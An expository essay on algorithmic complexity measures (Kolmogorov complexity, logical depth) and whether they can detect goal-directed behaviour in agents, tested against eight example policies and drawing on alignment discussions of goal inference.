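# Structured complexity and goal-directed behaviour: logical depth, sophistication, effective complexity and causal states

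## Policies, goals and Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin reached the idea independently in the 1960s, and it is now the standard measure of the information in a single object. It is a poor guide to structure. Ten thousand identical letters have a very low Kolmogorov complexity and ten thousand coin tosses a very high one, but neither is organised in the way a genome or a chess game is. From the late 1980s onwards, physicists and computer scientists proposed other quantities, meant to be low in both cases and high for highly structured objects. The main ones are logical depth, sophistication, effective complexity and the statistical complexity of causal states.

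Behaviour has the same two extremes. An agent that repeats one action forever shows no sign of a goal, and neither does an agent that acts at random. Purposeful behaviour seems to lie somewhere in between. An observer might therefore be able to use a measure of structure to detect that a system is pursuing a goal before anyone has guessed what the goal is. Such a test would be useful to AI alignment researchers, who want to notice unintended goals that a system has picked up in training. Whether the measures can provide this test depends on what they are applied to and on what "pursuing a goal" means.

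### Policies and behaviour records

At each step, an agent receives an observation from its environment and takes an action. The sequence of all observations and actions so far is the history. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, for every possible history. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) define it this way in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, and Cifuentes (2026) uses nearly the same definition in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, with states of the world in place of observations. A policy is deterministic if it puts all the probability on one action after every history, and Markovian if the probabilities depend only on the latest state. Two of Cifuentes's examples are about as simple as a policy can be. In a row of five positions, where any move may fail, one policy always moves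 left and another always moves right.

A policy specifies what the agent would do in every possible history, including those that never happen. An observer who has watched one run has seen only what the agent did in one history. So one might measure the complexity of three different objects.

- The full table of actions lists what the policy does after every history. Tables grow fast. With two possible observations per step, a deterministic policy needs about two million rows to cover twenty steps, one for each sequence of up to twenty observations.
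- The record of one run is the string of actions the agent took, in order.
- The joint record of one run sets each action beside the observation that came before it.

Some policies have small tables. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) study a simulated object on a grid that reacts only to its last move and the kind of cell in front of it. This gives 4 × 6 = 24 situations with four possible moves in each. There are therefore 4²⁴ (about 10¹⁴) possible tables, and 48 bits are enough to specify any one of them. Outside such toy worlds, an observer rarely has the table. The observer instead has a behaviour record, which is a finite string of actions, with or without the observations.

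It matters a good deal whether we measure the complexity of the actions alone or of the joint record of actions and states. A heater's pattern of switching on and off is, by itself, as irregular as the weather outside, but with the temperature readings included, one rule accounts for every switch. The drawback of the joint record is that much of its complexity may come from the environment rather than the agent, since in Cifuentes's formula the probability of a history is the product of the policy's probabilities for the actions and the environment's probabilities for the states that follow.

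### When a goal explains behaviour

Goal-directed behaviour has no agreed definition. Morgan Rogers proposes a workable approach in *Goal-directedness*, which is to compare explanations of an agent's behaviour that cite a goal with other kinds of explanation. Behaviour is goal-directed to the extent that the goal explains it better. Rogers considers an explanation good if it is accurate and simple and predicts a lot. The behaviour doesn't have to succeed, so an animal's flight from a predator can be goal-directed even if the animal is caught.

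Three examples that Orseau and colleagues take from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, one of them brought up to date, show the comparison at work. A falling stone might "want" to reach the ground, but that leaves the parabola of its path unexplained, and Newtonian physics predicts the path directly. A thermostat sits on the boundary: "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally short and predict the same things. The neural network that chooses moves in the Go program AlphaGo falls on the far side. A mechanical description of it is mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while the goal of winning at Go takes a few words to state. (The short statement has a hidden cost, since turning it into a predicted move requires the rules of Go and a great deal of computation.)

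The goal must explain the behaviour *better*, because some goal always fits. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah made this point against the view that any sufficiently rational agent must be goal-directed. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reduces his argument to two premises: any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. So maximising a utility function does not show that a system has a goal in the ordinary sense. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* illustrates the first premise with a creature that only twitches.

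The first premise has a short proof. For any deterministic policy, let the utility function assign 1 at each step as long as every action so far is the one the policy prescribes, and 0 from the first departure onwards. An agent that follows the policy receives 1 at every step, while an agent that first departs from it at step *t* receives only *t* − 1 in total. The policy is therefore optimal. For a policy that randomises, let the utility function reward every action to which the policy gives nonzero probability. The policy is again optimal, though other policies may now do equally well.

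Leike and colleagues use a construction of this kind to argue that if some behaviour is aligned with the user's intentions, then there is a reward function whose optimal policies produce it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that a reward function that rewards only one policy is of little practical use, because it would be easier to implement the policy directly. Such a function also fails as an explanation, because it only restates the behaviour. A short routine can recover the policy from the reward function by trying each action and seeing which one is rewarded, so the function's description cannot be much shorter than the policy's.

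Shah's point is correct, but it does not refute Rogers's comparison. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* grants that the argument is sound and adds that when it is a good idea to model something as a utility maximiser, it will tend to look goal-directed. "A good idea" must mean something like a model that is brief and predicts successfully. This suggests the proposal that short descriptions indicate goals, which requires a unit for measuring brevity.

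### Entropy and Kolmogorov complexity

There are two standard units of account, and both come in bits. Claude Shannon's entropy, from 1948, applies to a random source. If the source emits message *x* with probability *p*(*x*), its entropy is

H = Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ (1/*p*(*x*)),

summed over all messages. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten about 0.47 bits, and a source that always emits the same message has none. Entropy is also a length: the best possible code for the source needs, on average, between H and H + 1 bits per message.

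But entropy belongs to the source and not to any one message. As Grünwald and Vitányi (2010), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, observe, a source with only two possible messages has at most 1 bit of entropy, even if each message is enormously complicated in itself. Consider two records of 24 actions:

ABABABABABABABABABABABAB

AABABBBABAABBABBBAAABABB

An agent that tosses a fair coin at every step produces each sequence with probability 2⁻²⁴. The obvious difference between them is that the first has a shorter description, "print AB twelve times". There seems to be no shorter way to describe the second than to copy it out.

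Kolmogorov complexity makes this exact. Fix a universal machine U, that is, a computer able to run any program. Then

K(*x*) = the length in bits of the shortest program *p* for which U(*p*) = *x*.

*Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) gives examples of strings with low and high Kolmogorov complexity. A string of 10,000 ones needs only a short fixed loop and the number 10,000, which takes about 14 bits. The first *n* binary digits of π look patternless, but they also need only a fixed program and the number *n*. K(*x*) never exceeds the length of *x* by much, because a program can always contain the string and print it. Most strings have no much shorter program, because there are too few short programs to produce them all. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of any given length has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. A string without a noticeably shorter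 description is incompressible, and a long run of fair coin tosses is almost certain to be incompressible.

For a source with a simple, computable distribution, the expected Kolmogorov complexity of a message is close to the entropy, and the gap is at most the complexity of the distribution plus a constant. If an agent takes action A with probability 0.9 at each step, the record of its actions after 10,000 steps will have a complexity of roughly 4,700 bits.

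The conditional form, K(*x* | *y*), is the length of the shortest program that prints *x* when given *y* as input. For a joint record, it can measure how complex the actions are once the observations are known. For the heater, this is a small constant whatever the weather. But actions often change what the agent observes next, so later observations can reveal earlier actions. For example, if an agent steps left or right by coin toss and sees its own position, a program that receives all the observations at once can work out the actions from them. To prevent this, one can supply the observations one at a time and require the program to output each action before it receives the next observation. Orseau and colleagues compute the probability of a sequence of actions in this stepwise way.

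Kolmogorov complexity depends on the choice of machine, but only up to a constant. Suppose the shortest Java program for some string is 5,000 bits long. A Lisp program can consist of a translator from Java to Lisp followed by those 5,000 bits, so the complexity in Lisp is at most 5,000 bits plus the length of the translator. The same holds in the other direction. The invariance theorem states that for any two universal languages, the two complexities of a string differ by at most a constant C, which is the same for every string. The growth of K over longer and longer strings is therefore meaningful, but its value for a single short string, such as a short behaviour record, is nearly meaningless. The two 24-letter records above are far shorter than any translator, and one could design a language in which the second has a one-bit program.

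A harder limit is that no program can compute K. The proof adapts the old paradox of "the least number that cannot be described in less than twenty words", a phrase that itself describes the number in fewer than twenty. Suppose some program did compute K. Then another program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity is at least *m*. Say this search program takes 1,000 bits, plus about 2 log₂ *m* bits to specify *m*. With *m* = 10,000, the total is under 1,030 bits. This contradicts the requirement that no program shorter than 10,000 bits can print the string.

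One can still approach K(*x*) from above by running all programs in parallel, one step of each in turn, and recording the length of the shortest program that has so far halted with *x* as its output. This estimate never rises, and it eventually equals K(*x*). But there is no general way to tell when it has, because a shorter program may still be running and we cannot always determine whether it will halt. In practice, people use a file compressor such as gzip, and the length of the compressed file gives an immediate upper bound. This bound can be very loose. For example, a short program can print a million binary digits of π, but gzip barely shortens them.

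Even approximating Kolmogorov complexity from above can fail for a whole policy. The complexity of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it on every input. Grünwald and Vitányi note that someone who can only query the function can never confirm a candidate program, since it might go wrong on one of the infinitely many inputs not yet tried. Cutting the policy off at a fixed number of steps removes this difficulty by turning its table into a finite string, but the table then has millions of rows or more.

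### Eight test policies

Eight policies serve as fixed test cases for the measures. The thermostat, the minimax player, the cue-rememberer and the matching-pennies player each have a built-in goal. The constant policy, the random table, the coin-flipper and the hash-chain policy do not.

- The constant policy takes action A after every history. Even so, a suitable environment can make it look purposeful: in Cifuentes's row of five positions, always moving left is an optimal way to reach an end and jump straight back to the middle, provided that moves to the left fail no more often than moves to the right.
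- The random table comes from tossing a fair coin once for every history up to some fixed length and writing down the results. From then on the agent looks up its action. If the same observations come round again in a second run, it repeats itself exactly.
- The coin-flipper tosses a fresh fair coin at every step and ignores its observations. One run of it looks just like one run of the random table, and only a second run with the same observations tells them apart.
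- The thermostat reads the temperature at each step, turns the heater on if the reading is below a set point, and otherwise turns it off. Its goal is a room near that temperature.
- The minimax player plays a board game to win. It searches every line of play to the end, then works backwards on the assumption that each side picks its best move, with a fixed rule for ties. The program is short, and its running time grows exponentially with the number of moves left in the game.
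- The cue-rememberer sees a signal, left or right, at the entrance to a corridor. It then walks many steps past identical walls to a junction, where only the side that the signal showed leads to a reward. The right turn depends on one bit of information that no recent observation contains.
- The matching-pennies player and an opponent each show heads or tails, and the player wins if the coins match. Against an opponent who exploits any pattern, the best it can do is show each side with probability one half, independently every time. As a rule from histories to probabilities this is the coin-flipper's policy, and only the game around it supplies a goal.
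- The hash-chain policy starts from a short fixed seed and applies a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input in a way that nobody knows how to shortcut, a million times before each action. The first bit of the result decides between A and B, and the next million rounds start from there. The work serves no purpose, and to anyone without the seed the actions look like coin tosses.

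## Why Kolmogorov complexity does not single out goal-directed policies

### Goals as short descriptions

A goal usually has a much shorter description than the behaviour it produces. In the 2020 post *Goals and short descriptions*, Michele Campolo therefore proposed that low Kolmogorov complexity, relative to the size of the environment, is a sign of goal-directed behaviour.

Campolo starts from Shah's comparison of two noughts-and-crosses players. One applies the minimax algorithm to the rules of the game, and the other follows a long lookup table with an if-then entry for each position. They make exactly the same moves, but if the winning condition changes, the minimax player adapts and the lookup table fails. Shah's comparison was about generalisation, and Campolo adds that the two designs also differ in length.

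Suppose an agent can make *n* different observations and has two actions. A deterministic policy is then a string of *n* letters, one action for each observation. Most such strings are incompressible, so a typical lookup table has a complexity of about *n* bits. Now let D be a description of the environment, such as the map of a maze, and let *p* be a procedure that reads D and assigns a reward to each state. A reinforcement learning algorithm RL, which learns by trial and error to collect reward, turns those rewards into the policy π = RL(*p*(D)). This gives a bound on its complexity:

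K(π | D) ≤ K(RL) + K(*p*) + a small constant.

Nothing on the right-hand side grows with *n*. In Campolo's example, *p* assigns a reward of 1 to the exit of a maze and the same small negative reward to every other square, so it only has to recognise the exit on the map. With four possible moves, a lookup table takes 20,000 bits for a maze of 100 × 100 squares and two million for one of 1,000 × 1,000, while the exit-seeking program is the same length for both. If the rewards vary from square to square with no pattern, *p* has to list them all, and the policy can be as long as a lookup table.

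The bound holds only if the map D is given. In a maze without loops, the correct moves from all the squares determine the complete layout of the passages, so without D the exit-seeking policy is as complex as the maze. An observer who doesn't have the map could easily mistake the policy for an arbitrary table of moves.

Shah objected that a short description is not sufficient to make a policy goal-directed. The policy "always choose A" has a shorter description than any maze-solver, and Shah would not call it goal-directed. Campolo agreed, because such an agent does nothing to ensure that it can still perform A if circumstances become unfavourable. Campolo added that one could still call A the agent's goal, but that the agent does not pursue it robustly. Another participant suggested that the problem was locality, because the supposed goal concerns only the agent's own output. Campolo found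 this distinction useful here, but did not think that a goal must always be "part of the world".

Adam Shimi's *Locality of goals* defines the locality of a goal as the inverse of the distance one has to look from the agent to check whether it has achieved the goal. "My sensor reads 23" is extremely local, "keep the room at 23 °C" is less local, and "nobody anywhere dies of cancer" is hardly local at all. A robot that merely twitches has a goal only about its own output.

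Both replies give good reasons for excluding the constant policy, but neither reason involves program length. Robustness is about what happens when the environment changes. Locality is a property of a goal, so one must attribute a goal to the agent before measuring locality. More than one goal can fit the same policy. In Cifuentes's row of five positions, "always move left" also fits the less local goal of reaching the end of the row.

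Low complexity also does not indicate how hard an agent pursues its goal. Campolo considers a quantiliser, an agent that ranks its options and picks at random from the top few per cent instead of taking the best. In Campolo's view, a quantiliser and a maximiser have more or less the same goal but differ in how directed they are towards it. Their complexities barely differ, because changing a maximiser into a quantiliser takes only a few extra symbols.

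### How complex is AlphaZero?

A commenter on Campolo's post asked what the proposal implies for something like AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. The commenter supposed that checking for checkmate takes 100 bytes of code, training the agent takes 50,000 bytes of code, and the trained neural network takes up a billion bytes. Which of these sizes is the complexity of the agent?

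The 100 bytes define a win but don't produce moves, so they measure the complexity of the goal, not the policy. The billion bytes produce the moves, but so does a much shorter program that contains the training code, runs a year of self-play, and then runs the resulting network. If the training uses pseudo-random numbers, the program also needs their seed, which is short. The complexity of the policy is therefore at most about 50,000 bytes. It could be lower, since nobody has shown that this is the shortest program that produces those moves.

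The commenter arrived at the same figure and concluded that the original question was instead about which algorithm is running while the agent acts. That depends on whether the agent is a search agent or a discriminative agent. A search agent tries out actions and picks the one that best achieves the goal, while a discriminative agent goes straight from its inputs to an action, as a trained network does. Search agents generally have shorter code and need less data, but run more slowly. Kolmogorov complexity cannot distinguish them when they behave identically. The commenter observed that, given unlimited time, one can always train a network on a googol of answers from a search agent.

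Shah's noughts-and-crosses players also follow the same policy, so the policy's Kolmogorov complexity is the same for each of them. To distinguish them, Campolo describes each agent by a larger function, which takes an environment as input and returns a policy for it. Minimax is a short program for this function, whereas a lookup table needs new entries for every game. But a record of the agent playing one game doesn't reveal the larger function.

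Kolmogorov complexity has to ignore computing time because K(*x*) is defined as the length of the shortest program that prints *x*, however long that program takes to run. With a time limit, the complexity of *x* would depend on the limit. The actions of the hash-chain policy have a short description if the limit allows a million rounds of hashing per action, and probably no short description otherwise. A time limit would also undermine the invariance theorem, because a translator between two programming languages adds a fixed number of bits but can slow some programs far more than others.

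Because Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, it gives each string a single value, up to an additive constant. But it also counts the constant policy, the minimax player and the hash-chain policy as simple, although the first computes almost nothing and the other two compute a great deal.

### Is a random policy simple or complex?

People also disagree about whether policies that act at random are simple. Some say they can be, because "return true with probability one half" is a very short instruction for a machine with a source of random bits. Others object that randomness is complex by definition.

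Both claims are right, but one is about the coin-flipper's rule and the other is about its record. A program of a few dozen bits can compute the rule, while the record, like any long run of coin tosses, is almost certainly incompressible. In the random table, the coin tosses are part of the rule itself, so the rule takes one bit per history to specify.

If an agent contains a pseudo-random generator, as the hash-chain policy does, its rule and its record both have short descriptions, even if the record looks random.

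The table below lists the Kolmogorov complexity of the eight test policies. The last column gives the complexity of the actions in one run of *n* steps, with the observations supplied one at a time.

| Policy | Built-in goal | Complexity of the rule | Complexity of the actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant policy | no | low | low |
| Random table | no | one bit per history | about *n* bits |
| Coin-flipper | no | low | about *n* bits |
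| Thermostat | yes | low | low |
| Minimax player | yes | low | low |
| Cue-rememberer | yes | low | low |
| Matching-pennies player | yes | low | about *n* bits |
| Hash-chain policy | no | low | low |

If we measure the complexity of the rule, all four policies with a goal have low complexity, but so do three of the four without one. If we measure the complexity of the actions instead, requiring low complexity correctly excludes the coin-flipper, but it also excludes the matching-pennies player, which has a goal, and still admits the constant policy and the hash-chain policy, which do not. Campolo's argument therefore supports only a necessary condition. A policy that pursues a simple goal in a known environment has a short description, so a policy with no short description is not of that kind.

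### Recovering the goal from the simplest explanation

One possible fix is to require that the short description consist of a goal and a method of pursuing it. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) studied such descriptions in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* to find out whether a machine could work out what people want from what they do, given that people are not fully rational.

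Mindermann and Armstrong describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner *p*, a function that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill and biases. A pair (*p*, R) is compatible with a policy π if *p*(R) = π. They assume that the observer already knows the complete policy and the environment, so no further observation can help. Without more assumptions, every reward function is compatible with every policy, because some planner maps one to the other. The natural remedy is to apply Occam's razor and choose the compatible pair with the lowest Kolmogorov complexity.

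This doesn't work, because three degenerate pairs are always among the simplest.

- An indifferent planner outputs π whatever the reward function is, and the reward is zero everywhere.
- A greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever π prescribes and 0 for anything else.
- An anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward function is the negative of the greedy planner's.

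The proof starts from the simplest compatible pair. Applying its planner to its reward function gives π, and a few more instructions turn π into any of the three degenerate pairs. Mindermann and Armstrong call a programming language *c*-reasonable if such operations add at most *c* bits. In a *c*-reasonable language, each degenerate pair is therefore at most *c* bits more complex than the simplest compatible pair.

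A similar argument applies to the intended pair. If (*p*, R) is compatible with π, so is (−*p*, −R), where −*p* is the planner that reverses the sign of the reward function before applying *p*. The two pairs differ in complexity by at most *c* bits. An agent that walks efficiently to the exit of a maze may want to get out, or it may want to stay in and choose the worst possible actions for doing so. A machine that acted on the wrong interpretation would do the opposite of what the agent wanted.

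Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture, and argue without proving, that the reasonable pair, the one people would endorse, has a complexity well above the minimum. A reasonable pair has to determine how biased a person is in every situation, including why irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People's judgements about what is rational vary between cultures, and even within one person, so the pair seems to contain information that the policy does not. Centuries of attempts to find a simple theory of human rationality have failed.

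The published reply accepts the degenerate pairs but disputes this conjecture. The reasonable pair may be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate the policy, since human behaviour is very complex too. In that case, the degenerate pairs would have to contain the reasonable pair to produce π, and would be slightly longer. The reply also objects that the same argument would make Occam's razor useless in physics, which nobody believes. One can describe the history of the universe by simple laws and initial conditions, but also by an empty beginning and a "law" that lists everything that happens.

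The reply shows that the conjecture is open, but it has less force against the reversed pair. Physicists can accept equivalent formulations because they all predict the same events, and so can someone who only wants to predict an agent. But someone who wants to know the agent's goal has to use R on its own, and then its sign matters. A strict preference for the shortest program would break the tie by a few bits. Under the usual simplicity prior, which halves the probability of a hypothesis for each additional bit, a ten-bit difference gives odds of about a thousand to one. However, which pair is shorter can depend on whether the chosen language has a built-in command for maximising or for minimising.

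Simplicity also tends to favour explanations in which the agent succeeds. In *Goal-directedness*, Rogers gives the example of a wasp that drowns in a trap baited with sugar water. "It wants sugar" is surely the better explanation, but "it wants to end up in the trap" scores higher on most reasonable measures of accuracy, explanatory power and complexity. Armstrong argues similarly in *preferences as an instinctive stance* that a superintelligent AI that could predict human behaviour perfectly might conclude that humans are fully rational, and that it "would not be wrong."

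For the detection of goals, the indifferent planner is the most damaging of the degenerate pairs. It turns any short program for a policy into a short planner-reward pair, and any short pair is already a short program for the policy. The complexity of the simplest pair is therefore equal to K(π), give or take a constant, and requiring a goal in the description makes no difference. Nor does it help to insist on one fixed planner. With the greedy planner, the hash-chain policy maximises a reward of 1 for each action that matches the next hash bit, and this reward function is short. (Vanessa Kosoy's definition of goal-directed intelligence also weights goals by their simplicity, but it asks how well the policy achieves them.)

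Penalising running time doesn't remove the degenerate pairs either. Mindermann and Armstrong consider adding either the running time or its logarithm to the program's length. The indifferent planner with zero reward takes hardly any longer to run than the policy, so this pair still has one of the lowest totals.

### Middling complexity

If trivial behaviour has low complexity and random behaviour has high complexity, perhaps goal-directed behaviour is in the middle. One could take the ratio *k* of a record's complexity to its length and score the record by *k*(1 − *k*), which is zero at *k* = 0 and *k* = 1 and peaks at 0.25 when *k* = 0.5.

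An agent can score highly by choosing its actions with a biased coin. If it takes action A with probability 0.9 at every step, regardless of what it observes, a long record of its actions has a *k* of about 0.47 and a score of 0.249, almost the maximum. Changing the coin's bias can produce any value of *k* between 0 and 1. An agent that doesn't randomize at each step, but plays one fixed, patternless string of 5,000 actions and then repeats it, also scores close to the maximum.

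Goal-directed policies occur at both ends of the range of *k*. The thermostat's actions, given the temperature, have a *k* near zero, and the matching-pennies player's have a *k* near one. A goal can also require a lot of arbitrary knowledge. For example, suppose a robot opens 1,000 doors, each with its own random ten-digit binary code. A record of the keys it presses contains 10,000 incompressible bits, all of which it needs to open the doors.

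Any function of Kolmogorov complexity gives the same score to two records of equal length and complexity, even though one can come from an agent with a goal and the other from a suitably biased coin. Kolmogorov complexity combines a record's regularities and accidents into one total. To distinguish the agent from the coin, a measure has to use some further property of the description, such as how long it takes to run or how much of it states a rule.

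### Requirements for a better measure

A measure that could serve as a test for goal-directed behaviour would have to meet four requirements.

- It is low on both trivial and random behaviour. The constant policy, the coin-flipper and the random table test this.
- It is higher on goal-directed behaviour than on behaviour without a goal. The hard case is the hash-chain policy, which is neither trivial nor truly random and has no purpose. The matching-pennies player sets a limit on what is possible, because its policy is identical to the coin-flipper's. A measure that looks only at the policy must give both the same value, so it cannot meet this requirement and the previous one in full.
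- It is stable under recoding. Renaming the actions, or switching to another reasonable programming language, should not change which policies score high. Kolmogorov complexity does fairly well here, since a simple recoding changes it by only a few bits. Compressors do worse. If someone swaps A and B at every prime-numbered step, the shortest program grows only by the length of a test for primes, but gzip has no such test and its file may grow much more.
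- An observer can estimate it from behaviour records. These are finite, they often cover a single run, and they may omit the observations. A useful estimate also needs a known margin of error, which a compressor's upper bound lacks.

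## Logical depth: how long the shortest description takes to run

Short programs can produce the records of the constant policy, the minimax player and the hash-chain policy, but these programs take very different amounts of time to run. In 1988 Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, proposed measuring that time with a quantity called logical depth, which is roughly the running time of the shortest program that outputs an object.

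### Bennett's definition

Bennett motivates logical depth in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012) by comparing the programs that output a string *x* to rival explanations of a phenomenon. If the shortest program is the most plausible explanation, its running time is the number of steps in the most plausible history of *x*. Bennett thinks the organised objects we find in nature, even a single DNA molecule, all contain evidence of a long history.

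The running time of the one shortest program would be a fragile measure. A program one bit longer might run a million times faster, and the choice of programming language could decide which of the two is shorter. Bennett therefore considers every program for *x* and asks how compressible it is. If someone can shorten a program by *s* bits, then as an explanation of *x* it contains *s* bits of ad hoc assumptions. This gives the definition:

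A string *x* is *d*-deep with *s* bits of significance if every program that outputs *x* in fewer than *d* steps is compressible by at least *s* bits.

The number *d* measures the length of the history, and *s* measures the strength of the evidence for it.

Logical depth can also be defined using probability. Suppose a universal machine runs a program generated by coin tosses. Let Q(*x*) be the probability that it outputs *x*, and Q_d(*x*) the probability that it does so within *d* steps. The logical depth of *x* is the smallest *d* for which Q_d(*x*)/Q(*x*) is at least 2⁻ˢ. With *s* = 20, if the machine outputs *x*, the chance that it took less time than the depth is below one in a million. Antunes, Souto and Vitányi (2013) show in *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs* that a depth under the program-based definition carries over to the probability-based one with only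 a small change in *s*, though the converse is looser.

In *Sophistication vs Logical Depth*, Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues (2013) use a simpler variant:

depth_s(*x*) = the least running time of any program for *x* that is at most *s* bits longer than the shortest.

A program that qualifies under this variant cannot be compressed by much more than *s* bits, since the compressed form would then be shorter than the shortest program for *x*. But an incompressible program can still be far longer than necessary, for example if it reads a thousand random bits and ignores them. The variant is easier to apply to examples, and Bennett's own version is better for proofs.

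### Why constant and random records are both shallow

A record of 10,000 actions, all of them A, is shallow, meaning that its depth is not much greater than the time it takes to write it out. The shortest program is a loop that contains the number 10,000 and writes one letter on each pass. It takes about 10,000 steps, and no program can write 10,000 letters in far fewer.

Now suppose a record of 10,000 coin tosses is incompressible, so that the shortest program that prints it has at least 10,000 bits. A program that contains the whole record and prints it needs 10,000 bits for the record, about 27 to specify the length, and perhaps 50 for the printing instructions. This program is at most about 77 bits longer than the shortest one, so it is short enough to count at a significance level of 100 bits. It runs about as fast as the loop, so the random record is also shallow.

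In *Complexity and Dynamical Depth* (2014), Deacon and Koutroufinis object that logical depth, like Kolmogorov complexity, ranks a random string above an orderly one. This is true of Kolmogorov complexity but not of logical depth. They overlook that the shortest program for a random string essentially just prints it, which takes little time.

Logical depth is also low for the two agents on which the score *k*(1 − *k*) failed. A standard compression code shortens the biased coin's record to close to the minimum length, and decoding is fast. The repeated patternless string is shallow too, because a program can store it once and print it twice.

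A deep string must have a short, slow program and no fast program of similar length. Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues give an extreme example. They list all programs shorter than *n* bits and write 1 for each that eventually halts and 0 for each that runs forever. The resulting string has 2ⁿ − 1 bits, but about *n* bits are enough to describe it, because it can be reconstructed from the number of programs that halt. Given that number, one can run all the programs in parallel until that many have stopped, then write 1 for those and 0 for the rest. With *n* = 20, a 20-bit number and a short routine produce more than a million bits. The wait for the last program to halt grows faster than any computable function of *n*.

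### The significance level

The hash-chain policy shows how the choice of *s* affects depth. Suppose that its program takes 5,000 bits, including a 256-bit seed, that each hash is also 256 bits, and that no shortcut exists. Producing 10,000 actions then takes ten billion hashes.

A longer program can avoid some of this work by listing the first 1,000 actions, starting from the state that the chain has reached by then, and computing only the remaining 9,000. The list adds about 1,000 bits and saves a billion hashes, or a million hashes per extra bit. The depth keeps falling at this rate until *s* reaches about 5,000. At that point a program that lists all 10,000 actions is short enough to count, and the depth drops abruptly from about five billion hashes to the time it takes to write 10,000 letters.

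Depth can fall far more steeply than this. Antunes, Souto and Vitányi prove that for some sequence of increasingly long strings, one extra bit of significance reduces the depth from one that grows faster than any computable function to one that is computable. So a claim that a string is deep means little without a value of *s*. The hash-chain example also shows that short records are always shallow, since listing the policy's first 5,000 actions takes about as many bits as a program that computes them.

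One can also measure depth in bits by fixing a time limit. The computational depth of *x* at time limit *t* is the length of the shortest program that prints *x* within *t*, minus K(*x*). With a limit of nine billion hashes, the record of 10,000 actions has a computational depth of about 1,000 bits. Antunes, Costa and colleagues (2007), in *Computational Depth of Infinite Strings Revisited*, treat computational depth and Bennett's depth as instances of a more general measure.

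### The slow growth law

The slow growth law states that a fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, and that a fast random process can do so only with low probability. Bennett considers this law essential for any measure of organised complexity, and illustrates it with a flask of sterile nutrient solution. The second law of thermodynamics would allow the solution to turn into a bacterial culture by itself, but the slow growth law forbids this, except by an improbable accident. If someone adds a single bacterium, the flask soon fills with bacteria. This does not break the slow growth law, because copying an object barely changes its depth.

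For deterministic processes, the proof goes as follows. Let *p* be a fast program for *x* that is compressible by at most *s* bits, and let *q* be a short, fast program that turns *x* into *y*. Running *p* and then *q* produces *y* quickly. Since *p* can be recovered from any compressed form of this combined program, that form cannot be much shorter than the length of *p* minus *s*. The combined program is therefore compressible by at most *s* bits plus the length of *q*, up to a constant. So *y* has a fast, nearly incompressible program, which makes *y* shallow at a slightly higher significance level. The argument needs Bennett's own definition of depth, because the shortest program for *y* may be much shorter than the combined program if *q* discards most of *x*.

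A process that picks each action by coin flip can reproduce a given record of 10,000 actions from the hash-chain policy, but the probability is only 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

A deep record is therefore evidence of a long computation somewhere, though not necessarily in the agent. An agent that copies letters from a screen produces a deep record if the computer behind the screen has run for long enough. Supplying the observations along with the program, as one can for Kolmogorov complexity, removes this depth because copying takes almost no time.

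The long computation can also take place earlier, while the agent is being trained. A trained network like AlphaZero's picks a move quickly, but a program that contains the network is far too long to count as a near-shortest description of its moves, because much shorter training code can recreate the network. If no faster program of similar length plays the same moves, the depth of a long record of those moves includes a year of self-play. This requires a record longer than the training code. At five bits per move, 50,000 bytes of training code correspond to 80,000 moves, or 2,000 different games of 40 moves each.

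Depth in this sense measures how much computation went into making something, whether by training, evolution or thinking during the game. In *Complexity, Depth, and Sophistication*, Koppel calls this "evolvedness" and proves that for infinite strings it is equivalent to sophistication, after a suitable translation.

### The eight test policies

The table below gives results for the full table of actions, where each step has two possible observations, and for a long record of actions with the observations supplied.

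| Policy | Built-in goal | Full table | Long record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant policy | no | shallow | shallow |
| Random table | no | shallow | shallow |
| Coin-flipper | no | shallow | shallow |
| Thermostat | yes | shallow | shallow |
| Minimax player | yes | shallow | deep in some large games |
| Cue-rememberer | yes | shallow | shallow |
| Matching-pennies player | yes | shallow | shallow |
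| Hash-chain policy | no | shallow | deep, if no shortcut exists |

The full table for the coin-flipper and the matching-pennies player lists probabilities, all equal to one half. *Stochastic Process Turing Machines* (2024) points out that logical depth and similar measures apply only to deterministic machines. One can measure the depth of a randomising policy's probabilities, or of a record it produces, but the definition does not cover the random process itself.

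A system whose goal is easy to pursue leaves a shallow record, however long one watches it. The thermostat makes one comparison per step, and the cue-rememberer stores one bit, walks to the junction and turns. The robot that opens 1,000 doors with random codes also leaves a shallow record, because the quickest way to produce its key presses is to print them.

The hash-chain policy shows the opposite error. Its record is deep, but the computation that produced it serves no purpose. Deacon and Koutroufinis also object that logical depth takes no account of an object's meaning or function, and they are right on this point.

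Adding a little noise doesn't change either result. Suppose the hash-chain policy takes the wrong action one time in a hundred. A program can run the original chain and correct the errors using about 800 extra bits for 10,000 actions. The record is still deep, but only at significance levels up to about 4,200 bits instead of 5,000. Bennett also notes that padding a string with zeros or random digits has little effect on its depth. Depth is therefore largely stable under recoding, as long as the recoding is quick.

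The full table of the hash-chain policy is shallow because the policy ignores its observations. A table for 20 steps has about two million rows but only 20 different entries, one for each step, and a program can list them instead of computing them. The hashing program is shorter than such a list only when there are more than 5,000 steps. But the table then has more than 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ rows, and writing them takes far longer than hashing.

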